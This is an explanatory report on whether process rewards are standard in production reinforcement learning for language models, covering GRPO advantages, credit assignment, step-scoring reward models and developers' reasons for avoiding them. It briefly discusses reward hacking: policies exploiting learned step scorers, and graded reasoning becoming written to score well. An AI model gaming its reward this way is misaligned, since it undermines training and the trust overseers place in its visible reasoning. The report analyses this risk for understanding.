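# Process rewards in production reinforcement learning for language models: what is publicly known

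## Process rewards, outcome rewards and what "standard" would mean

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts tasks, receives a score called a reward for each attempt, and is updated to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This stage of training normally comes after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and then to imitate examples of good answers. Developers rely on it most for models that reason at length before answering, write software or use tools over many turns. An outcome reward depends only on the result of an attempt, such as whether the final number is right or the program passes its tests, while a process reward depends on the steps the model took along the way.

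Researchers have studied process rewards extensively, but it is less clear whether they are standard in training the models that companies release. This is partly because the term covers at least four kinds of signal, which work differently and may not be equally common.

Knowing whether process rewards are standard would help explain how current models gained their capabilities, including whether grading only the final result is enough to teach a model a task of a hundred steps or whether the steps must be graded too. It would also help show whether training grades a model's written reasoning. If it does, the model learns to write reasoning that scores well, and people who read that reasoning to find out what the model is doing have less reason to trust it. Some developers have adopted policies on grading reasoning because of this risk.

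### From attempts to updates

The policy is the model being trained. A trajectory is everything the policy produces in one attempt at a task, including its reasoning, tool calls and final answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes training as a cycle of sampling several answers to each of many questions, adjusting the policy towards the correct ones, and repeating, sometimes with the same questions hundreds or thousands of times.

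When a program can check the result, the reward can be a plain 1 or 0, known as a verifiable reward. In one of Lambert's examples, the model has to find the sum of the primes below 20, and a few lines of code extract its final answer and compare it with 77. In another, the model has to write a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, and the check runs the function on inputs with known outputs. A program cannot check an explanation of opportunity cost in this way, so the score has to come from a reward model trained on human preferences or a language model acting as grader.

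The update itself works token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each token in a trajectory, the algorithm computes the change to the model's parameters that would make that token more likely in that place, and multiplies the change by a number. A positive number makes the token more likely next time and a negative number makes it less likely. In the notation that Lambert uses, the change is

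Δθ ∝ Ψ_t · ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

where a_t is the token, s_t is everything before it, π_θ is the policy and Ψ_t is the multiplier. Most arguments about process rewards are arguments about Ψ_t: what information goes into it, and whether it differs from one token to the next.

Raw rewards make poor multipliers because they vary so much from sample to sample. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of how well the policy does on that task anyway, and what remains is the advantage. A popular way to get the baseline comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek that introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The policy makes several attempts at the same task, and the group supplies its own baseline:

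advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

The smallest case that works has two attempts. Suppose both tackle the sum of the primes below 20. The first lists the eight primes, adds them correctly and answers 77. The second lists the same primes, adds correctly as far as 41, then writes that 41 plus 17 is 57, and finishes at 76. The rewards are 1 and 0, so the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Every token of the first attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1. Every token of the second gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. (Software that uses the sample formula for the standard deviation arrives at plus and minus 0.71 instead. The signs stay the same.)

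So the update penalizes the correct list of primes and the five correct additions as heavily as the slip at 57. Likewise, if the first attempt had included a pointless detour before reaching 77, the detour would have earned +1 along with everything else.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the method with a group of five attempts, three of them right. The mean score is 0.6, and the advantage is about +0.82 for each right answer and −1.22 for each wrong one. Real groups are larger; *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 outputs per question. If all the attempts in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

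### The credit assignment problem

The credit assignment problem, working out which steps of a trajectory caused its result, is much older than language models. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a reward for each turn an agent takes, describes it as a long-standing difficulty in reinforcement learning when the reward arrives only at the end.

Giving every step in an attempt the same credit can still work, because the errors partly cancel. Good steps turn up more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so over many groups the algorithm raises the likelihood of whatever correlates with success. Some errors cancel exactly because attempts in a group often begin with identical text, as Sullivan and Koller (2025) point out in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*. If both attempts at the primes had opened with an identical list, the +1 and the −1 on those words would have summed to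 zero, and only the text after the attempts diverged would have affected the update. Sullivan and Koller prove that, if the loss averages over tokens and the model takes one update per batch, GRPO with an outcome reward is equivalent to training in which the reward for each shared opening is the average result of all the attempts that begin with it.

This report does not count the hidden credit in GRPO as a process reward, because it contains no judgement of the steps. It is an average of outcome scores, and it disappears as soon as two attempts word the same correct step differently. Counting it would mean that everyone who trains with GRPO on outcomes already uses process rewards, which would settle by definition whether they are standard.

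The problem gets worse as trajectories get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, puts the length of a single mathematical reasoning trace at roughly 500 tokens for school-level problems and 30,000 or more for hard competition problems. An agent that browses or edits code takes 10 to more than 100 turns, and its trajectories routinely contain 100,000 to over 500,000 tokens. If such an agent makes one wrong tool call at turn 3 and fails, the dozens of sensible actions that follow receive the same penalty as the mistake. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the technical report on a family of released models, describes trajectories of up to 192,000 tokens with thousands of intermediate actions, and calls standard outcome rewards insufficient for them.

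Other practitioners accept that outcome rewards assign credit imprecisely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, acknowledges that assigning credit over long trajectories is hard but calls outcome reward, spread over the whole trajectory, "the workhorse". *InftyThink+* (2026) deliberately gives every output in a trajectory the same reward, arguing that labels for individual steps are often noisy and hard to define in long reasoning. *VeriGate* (2026) describes an outcome reward from a trustworthy check as reliable and hard to game, but sparse. It describes step scores as denser, but says that those from a learned model can be biased, badly calibrated or open to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

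Whether process or outcome rewards work better depends partly on what the developer wants. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), an early comparison, measured errors in the final answer separately from errors in the written reasoning. Outcome feedback was enough to get the answers right and needed fewer labels, but getting the reasoning right required process feedback or something that approximated it.

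Scoring each step does not by itself ensure that credit goes to the right steps. In the version of GRPO for process rewards, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and the steps after it. If each attempt at the primes is split into three steps (the list, the addition and the answer), the first attempt scores 1, 1, 1 and the second scores 1, 0, 0. Normalising over all six scores gives +0.71 for a correct step and −1.41 for a wrong one. The list of primes in the second attempt then gets an advantage of 0.71 − 1.41 − 1.41, or about −2.1, and the faulty addition gets about −2.8. The correct list is penalised less than the addition, but still heavily, because of the errors after it.

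### Four kinds of signal

In the oldest sense of the term, a process reward is a score from a process reward model (PRM), a model trained to judge each step of a solution. Sullivan and Koller formally define a PRM as a function that divides a trajectory into consecutive pieces and assigns a number to each. An outcome reward is then the trivial case with a single piece. The number can express whether the step is correct, which is how human annotators usually label it, or whether the step helped. *TRACE* cites work that takes the second approach and defines a process reward as the change in the probability of eventually reaching a correct answer. Under that definition, a true but useless remark gets a score of zero, while the slip at 57 gets a large negative score because it almost rules out reaching 77.

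A process reward can also come from a fixed, unlearned rule that a program applies to the model's behaviour, such as a penalty for a repeated search, a loop or a malformed tool call. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes such a rule from a PRM, which predicts whether a step is good and can be fooled, whereas a programmatic check tests a declared property of the step and needs no labels. However, a rule can test only what someone has been able to specify. For example, a program can confirm that a tool call has the right form, but this does not establish that the call was wise.

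Graders are more flexible. A grader is a general language model that scores an answer or a whole trajectory, often against a rubric (a list of criteria). Whether it counts as a source of process reward depends on what it reads and what its instructions ask for, and the distinction isn't sharp. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that a language model told to judge only the final answer can still examine the intermediate steps while reasoning toward its verdict. If such a grader can see the policy's working, its "outcome" score may also reflect its assessment of that working.

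The last group of signals gives each token its own number. A critic is a model that predicts the policy's expected reward from any point in a trajectory. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm from which GRPO descends, trains a critic alongside the policy. If the expected reward drops sharply after a token, that token gets a negative advantage, even if the attempt later recovers. On-policy distillation also scores each token the policy wrote, by comparing a teacher model's probabilities with the policy's. Whether the teacher's signal counts as a reward is debatable. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), which tests trajectory-level, turn-level and token-level credit in training agents to edit video, includes a token-level method that trains with no reward term.

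Zhang cautions that scores from critics, PRMs and language-model judges are predictions or proxies. Measuring what a step contributed would require returning to the same state, taking a different step, and comparing the outcomes.

### What a score looks at and where it lands

It is easy to confuse what a reward is based on with where in the trajectory training applies it. The score can be based on the result alone or on the steps too, and training can apply one number to the whole trajectory or a different number to each step or token. A process reward is usually pictured as fine-grained in both respects and an outcome reward in neither, but in practice some rewards are fine-grained in only one.

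*Long-MDR* (2026), on training agents for long research tasks, is a clear example of a reward that depends on the process but applies to the whole trajectory. It includes penalties for loops and for repeated searches, and the search penalties apply even when the final answer is correct. These penalties are combined with the rest of the reward into one number per trajectory, from which the algorithm computes the advantages, so a sensible search in an otherwise repetitive trajectory shares the penalty. This report counts this as a process reward because it depends on the steps, although it does not help solve the credit assignment problem.

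In PPO with a verifiable reward, the reward depends only on the final answer, and the critic then spreads it unevenly over the tokens. The critic estimates which steps tend to precede success, without anyone having judged which steps are good.

Researchers have noticed this ambiguity. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) defines process supervision as the learner observing a reward at every step, and outcome supervision as observing only the total. It treats the type of reward model as a separate matter, because either type can be built from either kind of data. Zhang's survey also classifies methods separately by granularity and by technique.

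| Signal | Source of the number | What it looks at | Where it usually lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | A check, a reward model or a grader | The result | Whole trajectory |
| Learned step score | A PRM | Each step in its context | That step, sometimes earlier ones too |
| Rule-based process reward | A program | Particular behaviours, such as repeated searches | Whole trajectory, or the step at fault |
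| Trajectory grader | A language model with instructions | The answer and the steps | Whole trajectory |
| Critic | A model that predicts reward | The trajectory so far | Each token |
| Teacher | Another model's token probabilities | Each token in its context | Each token |

Developers' descriptions of their own training may not show whether the reasoning was graded. A single reward per trajectory may or may not take the reasoning into account, and a system described as using "token-level" credit may not grade the reasoning at all.

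### What would count as production, and as standard

A production pipeline is the training that produced a model released for use, whether as a paid service or as published weights. It excludes experiments done on the way to a release, even when they appear in the same report. For example, *DeepSeekMath* found that GRPO with process supervision outperformed GRPO with outcome supervision, but it ran that comparison on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, while the main model in the report had 7 billion. The result is evidence that process supervision helped in DeepSeek's 2024 experiment, but it doesn't show whether DeepSeek trains its released models that way.

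"Standard" has no settled meaning in this field. The three tests that follow are working definitions, with no outside authority behind them.

The most obvious measure of whether process rewards are standard is how many developers of released models use them. The number of papers is a poor substitute. Zhang counts 56 core methods for credit assignment published between January 2024 and July 2026, which shows research interest but gives little evidence of adoption. Sullivan and Koller, whose own paper belongs to this literature, write of the "limited adoption" of learned PRMs in reinforcement learning. Lambert warns that a technical report may leave out a technique its team used, so any count of developers is a minimum.

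What counts as standard also depends on whether step scores enter the reward or only filter data. A developer can use them to discard bad examples before training, or to pick the best of many answers afterwards, without training a policy to raise them. The best-known result in favour of process supervision comes from picking answers. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) used reward models to choose the best of 500 candidate solutions, and the model trained on step labels chose significantly better than those trained on outcomes. Using a reward model in training is harder than using it for selection, because the policy is under constant pressure to exploit the reward. If most developers turned out to use step scores only for cleaning data, it would be accurate to say that PRMs are standard in data preparation.

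The remaining test is how much weight the process reward carries, which is likely to be the hardest to judge from developers' reports. Formulas commonly combine process and outcome terms. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) sets the advantage of each action to the outcome advantage plus Ω times a process reward. Suppose that in the failed attempt at the primes, which has an outcome advantage of −1, each correct step earns a process reward of +1 and the wrong step earns −1. At Ω = 0.1, the correct steps get −0.9 and the wrong step gets −1.1, which is only slightly different from outcome training. At Ω = 1, they get 0 and −2, and the model no longer unlearns its correct steps. A report could describe either version as using process rewards. The MiniMax-M2 report gives a similar formula, with one coefficient on a process term, another on a speed term,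 and none on a performance term.

A process reward's influence depends on more than its coefficient. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* compares two settings of its process weight and describes a point in training after which updates use only the outcome reward, so reporting a single weight would be misleading. Rules can also act as gates. In *Long-MDR*, making more than one tool call in a round sets the entire reward to zero, even if the answer is correct. Such a gate overrides all other rewards when it triggers, but it has almost no effect on the later stages of training if the policy learns early to avoid it.

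## Learned models that score each step

A process reward model (PRM) usually starts as an ordinary language model. Researchers split worked solutions into steps, label each step and train the model to predict the labels, so that it can score steps nobody has labelled. The labels account for most of the expense and determine what the score means. A model trained to predict whether a step is correct can give it a very different score from a model trained to predict the chance of reaching a correct final answer from that step.

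### Steps and human labels

In mathematics a step is usually a line. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, OpenAI researchers fine-tuned the solution-writing model to put each step on its own line. Free-flowing reasoning has no such boundaries. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists defining a step as one of the main challenges in training PRMs. Some methods merge neighbouring lines, and others use the model's confidence to decide where one step ends.

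The most direct way to label the steps is to ask people. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, a team at DeepMind showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. A mistake was major if the step contained a false statement or if the solver could no longer reach the right answer without undoing that step. The team labelled every step before the mark as correct and the rest as incorrect. After discarding about a fifth of the data, mostly because annotators disagreed or problems were ambiguous, the team had 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels.

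OpenAI's dataset, PRM800K, is much larger, with 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Annotators marked each step up to the first wrong one as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral meaning subtly misleading, or technically valid but unhelpful. To make the best use of their time, OpenAI mainly chose solutions that ended in a wrong answer but that its best PRM so far had rated highly, since the PRM must have missed at least one mistake in each. In a smaller simulation, selecting solutions in a similar way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random.

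Even careful annotators make mistakes. *DeepSeekMath* puts the share of wrong labels in PRM800K at about 20%.

### Labels from sampled completions

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with sampling. They cut a solution off after a given step, had a second model (the completer) finish it several times, and counted how many completions reached the known answer. The fraction that succeed estimates the value of that point, meaning the probability of getting the right answer from there.

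Suppose that 6 of 8 completions succeed when the completer takes over after step 2, but only 2 of 8 succeed when it takes over after step 3. The estimated value has fallen from 0.75 to 0.25, which makes step 3 suspect without anyone having read it. With eight samples, each value has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 8), or about 0.15, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.22. A fall of 0.5 is therefore probably real, but a fall from six successes to five could easily be chance.

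Wang and colleagues considered converting the counts into either soft labels, which are the fraction of completions that succeed, or hard labels, which are 1 if any completion succeeds and 0 if they all fail. With hard labels, steps 2 and 3 in this example both get a 1, so the suspect step is labeled as good. They still trained on hard labels because these fit standard language-model training more easily, and they found that the choice made little difference to the PRM's performance.

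They also compared the labels with their own judgements of 160 steps. With four completions per step, 86% of the hard labels were right. More completions made the hard labels less accurate, since each extra attempt is another chance to reach the right answer by luck from a bad step. The soft labels moved closer to the human ones as the number of completions grew.

A label made this way depends on the completer as well as the step, because a strong completer may recover from an error and a weak one may fail even after a sound step. Wang and colleagues got better labels from larger completers, and much worse ones from a completer that had not been trained on the questions. This suggests that sampling works best on problems the completer can already solve fairly often, which limits its use on problems that models can barely solve.

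Sampling costs less than paying experts but still takes a lot of compute. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), solutions in ProcessBench, a test of how well models find the first error, average 7.1 steps. At eight completions per step, labeling a solution of that length takes about 57 completions, and the *Math-Shepherd* dataset contains roughly 440,000 solutions. A later method, OmegaPRM, reduces the work by using binary search to find the first error. If any completion from the middle of a solution succeeds, the first error is probably in the second half; otherwise, it is probably in the first. A 16-step solution then needs about four checks instead of 16. Other methods keep only labels on which sampling and a language-model judge agree, or check the steps with formal verification software.

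### Correctness, value and progress

A valid step can have a low value if it commits the solver to a long calculation that usually goes wrong, and a false step can have a high value if the error doesn't prevent a correct final answer. In an example from the DeepMind paper, a model has to work out how many face masks someone uses in two days. The model correctly finds that he uses six a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies by two and gets the right answer, 12. An annotator would mark that step wrong, but almost any completion from it would reach the right answer.

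A third kind of score, often called progress, is the change in value from one step to the next. The table extends the sampling example to a whole solution.

| Point in the solution | Successful completions | Value | Change in value | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first step | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | | |
| Step 1 restates the problem | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0 | Correct |
| Step 2 finds a useful substitution | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | +0.25 | Correct |
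| Step 3 makes a sign error | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | −0.50 | Wrong |
| Step 4 continues accurately from step 3 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0 | Unclear |

Step 4 has a low value only because of the error before it, so scoring it by the change in value correctly does not penalize it. Whether step 4 is correct is harder to define, because it follows validly from a false statement. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by having its PRM predict only where the first error is.

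The choice matters more when the scores are used as a reward. If each step earns its value, restating the problem earns 0.5, and restating it five times earns 2.5. A correctness score has the same flaw, since every true remark earns a point. If each step instead earns the change in value, the intermediate values cancel, and the total is always the final value minus the starting value. In the table this is 0.25 − 0.50 = −0.25, and extra restatements would not change it.

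*Rewarding Progress* (2024) argues for rewarding the change in value at each step, as measured by a separate model, called the prover, rather than by the policy in training. A useful prover has to succeed from some positions and fail from others, because one that always succeeded or always failed would show no change at any step. Using the resulting scores to guide a search for answers gave more than 8% higher accuracy than using an outcome reward model, and the search was 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient.

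Researchers call all these kinds of models PRMs, and an outcome reward model can behave much like one. The outcome model in the DeepMind study predicted after every step whether the final answer would be right, an estimate of value. Although it was trained only on labels for final answers, its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the final answer internally, but they warn that the effect may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers.

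### Training on the labels

The usual PRM outputs a number r between 0 and 1 after each step. Training minimises the cross-entropy between these numbers and the labels y:

loss = −Σ_i [ y_i log r_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − r_i) ]

where i runs over the steps. For a correct step (y = 1), an output of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while an output of 0.1 adds 2.3. Once trained, the model can score every step of a solution in a single pass.

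A generative PRM writes a critique of the step before giving its verdict. The score is often the probability the model assigns to the word "yes" at the end. Liu and colleagues conclude that generative reward models are usually more accurate but need more compute to run and are harder to train. The extra compute matters most in reinforcement learning, where a PRM may have to score every step of many attempts at each task.

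Comparing whole solutions requires combining each solution's step scores into one number. OpenAI multiplied the scores, which gives the estimated probability that every step is correct. Wang and colleagues used the lowest score. A solution with ten steps that each score 0.95 gets 0.60 under the first rule and 0.95 under the second, so multiplication favours short solutions.

### Ranking answers at run time

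A PRM can rank answers at run time, filter training data or supply the reward. Ranking is the simplest use, because the system just shows the user the answer with the highest score. A PRM can also guide a search by scoring unfinished solutions, so that the policy continues only the promising ones. Neither ranking nor guided search changes the policy's parameters.

In 2022, the DeepMind team tested ranking on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A 70-billion-parameter model generated 96 solutions to each problem. Without a reward model, taking the most common answer gave the wrong result on 22.3% of problems. An outcome reward model cut this to 14.8%, and a PRM to 14.1%. Among solutions with the right answer, 11.4% contained a wrong step without a reward model, 4.4% with the outcome model and 3.5% with the PRM. Most of the improvement came from using a reward model of either kind, and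 step labels added only a little more.

OpenAI found a larger difference the following year on MATH, a set of harder, competition-style problems. Its PRM, fine-tuned from GPT-4, picked a correct solution to 78.2% of the 500 test problems. The PRM's lead over the outcome model and majority voting grew with the number of candidate solutions. On recent physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics exams, with 100 candidates per question, the PRM scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

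The comparison was confounded because the two reward models had trained on different solutions. The outcome model had about ten times as many, drawn at random, while the PRM had mostly convincing solutions with wrong answers. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with smaller models, using the large PRM in place of human annotators so that every reward model could train on the same solutions. Step labels still produced better results at every quantity of data. This suggests that better examples alone don't explain the advantage, although the second test depends on labels from a model.

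The researchers used the step labels to train the reward model, kept the generator fixed, and deliberately left reinforcement learning for later work. The abstract's statement that a "process-supervised model" solves 78% of the problems is therefore easy to misread as a claim about reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that a PRM is good at choosing among answers, but it does not directly support the later speculation that OpenAI used PRMs to train o1, its first reasoning model.

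### Filtering training data

A solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, as with the face masks, and checking only the answer won't catch it. A PRM can remove such solutions before another model is trained to imitate them. The PRM's errors matter less here than in reinforcement learning, because the developer loses only one example when it wrongly rejects a good solution.

Meta used learned step scores in the production pipeline for Llama 3, a family of models with openly published weights. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes training step-wise reward models to remove solutions with incorrect intermediate steps from the fine-tuning data. For harder problems, Meta also used learned step scores to guide a tree search that produced new solutions to train on. In both cases, Meta used the scores to choose which examples Llama 3 would imitate, not to reward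 the model's own attempts.

Filtering and rewarding can overlap. The DeepMind study included a form of reinforcement learning called expert iteration. At each step of a problem, the policy generated 96 candidates and continued from the one the PRM scored highest. The team then fine-tuned the policy on the finished solutions and repeated the cycle. The scores filtered the policy's own attempts, and each round of training made high-scoring steps more likely.

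Step labels brought no advantage in that experiment. When the reward model also ranked the final answers, expert iteration with the PRM had a 12.9% error rate, compared with 12.7% for expert iteration that selected whole solutions with the outcome model. When the policy gave its single most likely answer, the error rates were 34.4% and 31.2%. However, the PRM had human labels for only 1,560 solutions, while the outcome model could learn from 96 automatically labelled attempts at each training problem. The experiment is therefore a fair comparison of what each method achieved with the labels it had, but a poor test of which kind of label is better.

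PROF, a more recent method, filters attempts during reinforcement learning, discarding those for which the PRM and the outcome signal disagree. A PRM can therefore affect training even when the reward is only a check of the answer.

### Supplying the reward

Wang and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, using their PRM to give a reward at the end of each step. They compared these with models that received one reward per solution from a learned outcome model. The percentages below are for each model's single most likely answer.

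| Model and test | Before | PPO with outcome model | PPO with PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B on GSM8K | 66.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B on MATH | 19.2 | 20.8 | 21.6 |
| Mistral-7B on GSM8K | 77.9 | 81.8 | 84.1 |
| Mistral-7B on MATH | 28.6 | 31.3 | 33.0 |

The PRM beat the learned outcome reward model in all four comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. No run used PPO with a direct check of the final answer, although the answers were available and had been used to produce the labels for both reward models. The table therefore doesn't show whether step scores would also improve on a verifiable reward.

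In the same experiments, the PRM lost its advantage over majority voting after reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, ranking Mistral-7B's solutions to MATH problems with the PRM gave 37.3% accuracy, compared with 35.1% for majority voting. Afterward, the PRM gave 41.1% and majority voting gave 42.3%. Wang and colleagues concluded that the original PRM was no longer good enough to judge the improved policy. A PRM used for reward may therefore need retraining as the policy changes, which brings back some of the labelling work.

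Some of the *Math-Shepherd* researchers worked at DeepSeek, whose *DeepSeekMath* report in 2024 applied the idea to GRPO. If R is the set of PRM scores for every step of every attempt in a group, and r_i,j is the score for step j of attempt i, then the normalised score is

r̃_i,j = (r_i,j − mean(R)) / std(R)

and the advantage of a token at position t in attempt i is

A_i,t = Σ r̃_i,j, over every step j that ends at or after t

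The sum passes later errors back to earlier steps, as in the example of the primes, and also makes the advantage depend on the number of steps. The first token's advantage is the sum of eight positive terms in a solution with eight above-average steps, but of only four in an equally sound solution with four steps.

In DeepSeek's comparison on its smaller model, the version trained with process rewards ended with higher scores on GSM8K and MATH than the version trained with outcome rewards. Here too, the outcome rewards came from a learned model.

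It is less clear whether DeepSeek used step scores to train the 7-billion-parameter model it released, which scored 88.2% on GSM8K and 51.7% on MATH. DeepSeek built the reward model's training set by the *Math-Shepherd* method, which suggests that it did. However, the account of that run does not specify which version of GRPO was used, and the *Math-Shepherd* team had also trained outcome models. If the reward did come from a PRM, this would be an early case of a released model trained with learned step scores, though the model was specialised for mathematics. DeepSeek decided against PRMs when it later trained R1, its general reasoning model.

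In newer research, Gadetsky and colleagues did compare PRMs with verifiable rewards. They trained a PRM without any labels, using the probabilities that an existing language model assigns to "correct" and "incorrect" marks placed after each step. As a reward for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, this PRM produced accuracy 4% higher than a check of the final answer did. A PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K did worse, because policies quickly learned to exploit it. The unsupervised PRM also had this problem, but to a lesser degree.

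The two surveys reach different conclusions about PRMs in reinforcement learning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that PRMs can significantly improve it on tasks that demand a lot of reasoning. Liu and colleagues find that PRMs are better than outcome models at ranking answers but do not outperform them in reinforcement learning, probably because scarce training data makes the step scores noisy. Zheng and colleagues rely largely on papers that each proposed a PRM method and reported gains for it. Both conclusions are compatible with the results from DeepMind and *Math-Shepherd*, where step scores brought a modest gain or none over a learned outcome model.

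There is much less evidence about released models. Zheng and colleagues' July 2026 survey gives examples of reinforcement learning with PRMs, all of which are research methods or an open-source toolkit, applied to tasks such as mathematics, database queries and web agents. None is a developer's account of how it trained a flagship model. This is only weak evidence that developers avoid PRM rewards, because a survey of methods can easily miss a sentence in a technical report. But neither the survey nor the experiments above establish that any model released in 2025 or 2026 was trained with a PRM's scores in its reward.

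## Why several developers left learned step scores out of reinforcement learning

In January 2025 two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, published accounts of training reasoning models without a PRM. The more detailed account is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's general reasoning model. Three of its core contributors, Peiyi Wang, Zhihong Shao and Runxin Xu, knew PRMs well, having worked on *Math-Shepherd*.

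DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero with two rules and no learned reward model. One rule checked the answer, and the other checked that the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A PRM would have had to improve on that result to justify the extra resources it required.

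R1 itself went through more training stages. DeepSeek kept the rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks and added learned reward models for general requests. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but the safety model scored the whole response, including the reasoning. Another rule rewarded keeping the reasoning in one language. So some of R1's rewards depended on its reasoning, but none judged whether individual steps were correct.

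DeepSeek had tried PRMs early in the project and lists them among its unsuccessful attempts, for three reasons:

1. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling does not scale.
3. The policy inevitably learns to exploit a learned scorer. Retraining the scorer takes more compute and complicates the pipeline.

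*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, finds the same reasons in the original January 2025 text of DeepSeek's report. DeepSeek kept them when it revised the report, a version of which appeared in *Nature* in 2025.

DeepSeek's case against PRMs is narrower than people sometimes suggest. DeepSeek grants that PRMs are good at ranking answers and guiding a search, and warns that its own failure with them does not prove that they cannot produce good reasoning models. It gives no scores from its PRM experiments and does not name the model it used. In the first phase of the project, reinforcement learning on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME even without PRMs, so if DeepSeek tested PRMs on those models, the results are weak evidence against them.

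Moonshot's shorter account, *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025), reports strong results without PRMs and argues against penalising wrong steps at all. Neither developer's account establishes how it trains its models in 2026.

### Where a step ends

By the end of training, R1-Zero's attempts could be up to 65,536 tokens long, and they included approaches that the model proposed, checked and abandoned. If the model tries a substitution and rejects it after it fails, that passage could count as one sound step, or as a wrong step followed by a correct one.

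*PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the placement of step boundaries matters. Its method combines a PRM's scores with an outcome reward and cuts each solution at five points where the policy was especially uncertain about the next token, often at words such as "however" or "wait". After training this way, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 64.4% of the MATH test problems. With evenly spaced cuts it solved 29.8%, and with random cuts 2.4%. Before this training, the model had solved 49.8% when given four worked examples. The same PRM could therefore improve the policy or ruin it, depending on where the steps ended. A PRM probably gives low scores to fragments that are cut off in the middle of a calculation.

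This supports DeepSeek's first reason, although it also shows that a simple rule can work for solutions of up to 2,048 tokens.

In another approach, *CLIFF* (Han, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) uses a general language model to find only the first mistake in each failed attempt. The paper tests three such judges on 50 flawed solutions in which human experts had marked the first mistake. The best judge was off by 1.2 sentences on average and the worst by 4.5. That is too imprecise to isolate a single faulty line, but precise enough to separate most of the good reasoning from most of the bad.

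### Whether a step is correct

The best evidence for DeepSeek's second reason comes from *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Alibaba's Qwen team. The team first applied the *Math-Shepherd* method on a larger scale. They collected about 500,000 problems, generated six to eight solutions to each, and labelled every step by sampling eight completions from it.

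When choosing among eight solutions, the better of the two PRMs averaged 65.5% across seven tests, slightly below the 66.2% average for majority voting. A PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K averaged 64.9%.

They then compared ways of labelling steps, using ProcessBench to measure how well each PRM found the first error. The score is the harmonic mean of the PRM's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. Omni-MATH is the hardest of the benchmark's four problem sets.

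| Source of the step labels | Solutions | Average score | Score on Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 7.7 |
| Sampling, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 19.8 |
| Language-model judge, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 36.1 |
| Human annotators, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 44.3 |

The PRM trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, although its dataset was the smallest, and its lead was largest on hard problems. On olympiad-level problems, the PRM trained on Qwen's sampled labels recognised only 41.3% of fully correct solutions as correct. Used as a reward, it would have marked down sound steps in more than half of those solutions.

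Zhang and colleagues say the weakness arises because sampling estimates a step's value, whereas the PRM is supposed to judge whether the step is correct.

The order reversed when the PRMs ranked whole solutions. The one trained on Qwen's sampled labels picked answers best, and the one trained on human labels was among the weakest. Many existing PRMs also gave their lowest score to the final answer, which suggests they had partly turned into outcome models. Good ranking is therefore poor evidence that a PRM can judge steps. This may help explain why, in the survey by Liu and colleagues, PRMs' advantage in ranking does not carry over to online reinforcement learning, where the policy trains on its own new attempts.

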